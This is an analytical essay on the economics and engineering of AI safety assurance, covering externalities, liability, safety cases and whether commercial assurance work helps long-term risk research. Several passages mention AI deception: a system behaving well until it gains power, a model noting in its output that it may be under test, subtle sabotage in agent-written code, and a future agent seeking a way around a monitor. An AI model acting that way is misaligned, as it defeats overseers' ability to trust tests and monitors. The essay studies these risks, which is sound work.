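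Stricter liability would not change this decision, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has. A developer worth more than $2 billion would buy the test if it expected to pay for the damage. But the problem returns with larger disasters, since even a company worth $1 trillion could pay for only 5% of a $20 trillion catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but insurers avoid covering losses that would strike many customers at once. A government could instead require the test or pay a little over $1.5 million towards it. Five similar developers could also share the same test, and each would gain by paying $400,000, but some might hold back in the hope that the others would pay.

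Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Critch compares existential risk to air pollution, where a driver gets to work on time while everyone shares the harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a paper by Jason Matheny that describes extinction risks as market failures, because a person who invests in reducing them gets "no perceptible benefit".

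Product makers can also leave outsiders to bear the harm their products cause. Narayanan and Kapoor point to garment factories, steamboats and mines, whose owners competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. The share a company bears depends heavily on whether people can trace the harm back to it. When a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian, the harm was easy to trace to the company, which lost its permits within weeks. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds have done, so social media companies have had less reason to change their feeds.

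Even a government that wants to prevent catastrophes may doubt that a particular test is worth the money. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risks that Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative include catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent.

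Suppose the $10 million saving in the second example assumes that the danger is real. A government that sees only a 10% chance of that would value the test at $1 million and decline it too. It would pay only if it thought the chance was above 20%. By contrast, buyers of robots already know that a moving arm can hurt people.

Developers buy some outside tests, as Anthropic's agreement with Accenture shows. They may worry about their reputations or future laws, or want to prevent harm. A company may also need the same work to make its product useful. Critch argued in 2020 that Uber, Google and Amazon would never neglect robustness, meaning reliable performance when conditions change, because they could not sell their products without it. He also predicted that tools for understanding how models work would become profitable. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire supports this.

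Critch expects companies to neglect work that is "both hard and not profitable". His main example is getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate, especially across borders where no single regulator is in charge. He compares the danger to a medical bill that arrives because the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient each assumed that someone else had obtained approval. All three wanted the patient to get treatment, but none was clearly responsible for the mistake. A certifier would have trouble selling a solution to this kind of problem because there is no obvious customer.

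### Which engineering methods carry over

In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers developing a critical system such as an autopilot first describe the aircraft and its surroundings and state what the autopilot must do. They look for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that these requirements deal with every hazard. They then specify how the autopilot will work and verify that the finished system meets the requirements. An assurance case, a more general form of the safety case, explains why all this is enough.

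The developer of a frontier model cannot complete the early steps because it does not know where customers will use the model. The same model might help with homework or run a chemical plant, and these uses have completely different hazards. Like other learned components, the model is also difficult to specify and verify, so testers resort to random trials and deliberate attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby say give very low confidence.

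Experience in aviation suggests the missing early steps are a serious problem. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from wrong or incomplete requirements, not from a failure to verify the system against them. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the engineers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, more thorough testing of a frontier model would not reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to include.

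Developers can still use hazard analysis if they apply it to particular uses of a model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend studying a range of representative applications, not just the worst imaginable case. A developer could work with a hospital on medical notes and with a manufacturer on industrial controls, and analyse each use in full. This would not cover everything people do with the model, but it would show whether the safeguards work in realistic settings.

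Guards used in product safety can also help with long-term risk. Bloomfield and Rushby object that developers mostly respond to dangerous behaviour by adjusting the model itself, and would prefer an independent system that checks what the model does. Such a guard works well if checking an action is easier than producing it. A simple program can stop an AI agent from sending files outside the company. But if the agent writes 10,000 lines of code for a safety experiment, finding subtle sabotage may be as hard as writing the code.

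Engineers also prefer to make an accident impossible rather than unlikely. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is improbable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that developers could similarly limit a model's ability to help with weapons by changing how they train it. This would be weaker protection than the reactor's, because a user might supply the missing information or the model might work it out.

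Feakins and colleagues make this suggestion as part of a criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have written sketches of them. But most of this work addresses only whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that a developer who only finds no problem in the finished model has not made a comparable case.

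A safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that people write to approve a decision they have already made. Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for frontier AI, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers use a proper safety case to organise that work from the start. This is a good answer for a developer that is willing to change its plans, but less reassuring if the developer has a release date to meet and can choose which doubts to write down.

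Planning for recovery helps with some societal risks but not others. Engineers try to prevent errors, design systems to fail safely, and plan how to restore service afterwards. Waymo can recall its cars, and a hospital can switch off a bad sepsis model. But a developer cannot retrieve a model once someone has stolen and copied it, and nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread, so reducing these risks depends almost entirely on prevention.

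Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful that ordinary product development will filter out dangerous systems. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of something important. This is a sensible account of how people discover clumsy failures.

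The argument is weaker for a system that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. But when Apollo examined GPT-6 Astra, the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. A robot arm's detector works the same whether or not an inspector is present, so product testers rarely have to deal with this problem.

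### Whether commercial work helps or gets in the way

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that visible short-term safety benefits can sustain investment in work on long-term existential risk, but gives no data. Profits from product assurance are unlikely to pay for much of that work. Outside assurance work on robotaxis, medical devices, machine sensors and AI agents comes to roughly $110 million a year. At a 10% profit margin, that would leave $11 million, far less than METR alone recently raised in six months. A company that sells monitoring software widely could earn far more, but its investors would have to agree to spend the money on research that may never sell.

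Commercial work could help more by making regulation practical. Critch argues that governments find it hard to impose a requirement that companies can dismiss as technically impossible. Companies have a weaker excuse if researchers are one year away from meeting the requirement instead of ten. If thousands of businesses already bought software that records everything an AI agent does and can stop it, legislators could demand the same of frontier developers with some confidence that it would work. Legislators did something similar for electrical safety when they adopted a mark that insurers already required.

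The opposite worry is that one kind of work takes attention and money from the other. Häggström points out that this happens only if the total is fixed. Interest in one danger of AI may make people care more about AI's effects in general, including its other dangers. He cites two preliminary studies. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias, increased during 2023 after a surge of publicity about existential risk. The other, an experiment, found that people who had first read about extreme risks were more willing to support work on ethical problems.

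These studies are some evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present concerns, but many other things happened in AI in 2023 that could have affected the results. Neither study examined whether paid product work draws resources away from long-term research. The main constraint may be skilled people rather than money. If 100 people can do a certain kind of test and product companies hire 20 of them, only 80 remain for other work until more people learn the skill. Good salaries should attract more people to the field over several years, so this shortage is probably temporary, but it could still matter if dangerous systems arrive before it ends.

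False comfort is a more serious problem. Critch and Krueger warn that a technique that works on present AI but fails on more powerful systems could create a "false sense of security". Suppose a company's monitor stops all 10,000 test attempts by current agents to steal data. By the 3/*p* rule, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such attempts would succeed. That is a strong result for a customer who uses those agents, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about a future agent that understands the monitor and looks for a way around it.

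Better safety methods may also lead companies to release AI sooner. Critch expects robustness research to have this effect. If a company will release an agent once it fails fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, better methods might bring the release forward by a year without making the agent any safer at release. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in a comment on Critch's post. He thinks companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so a company that can make its product more reliable at lower cost will often do so.

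Neither Christiano nor Critch offers data, but Christiano's account fits some products well. Hospitals can compare accuracy figures, so a maker has a reason to exceed the minimum, as Aidoc did with its CT software. Customers cannot easily see how much a frontier model adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and most of the benefit of reducing that risk would go to other people. For that kind of safety, Critch is more likely to be right that companies will do only what they must to release the model.
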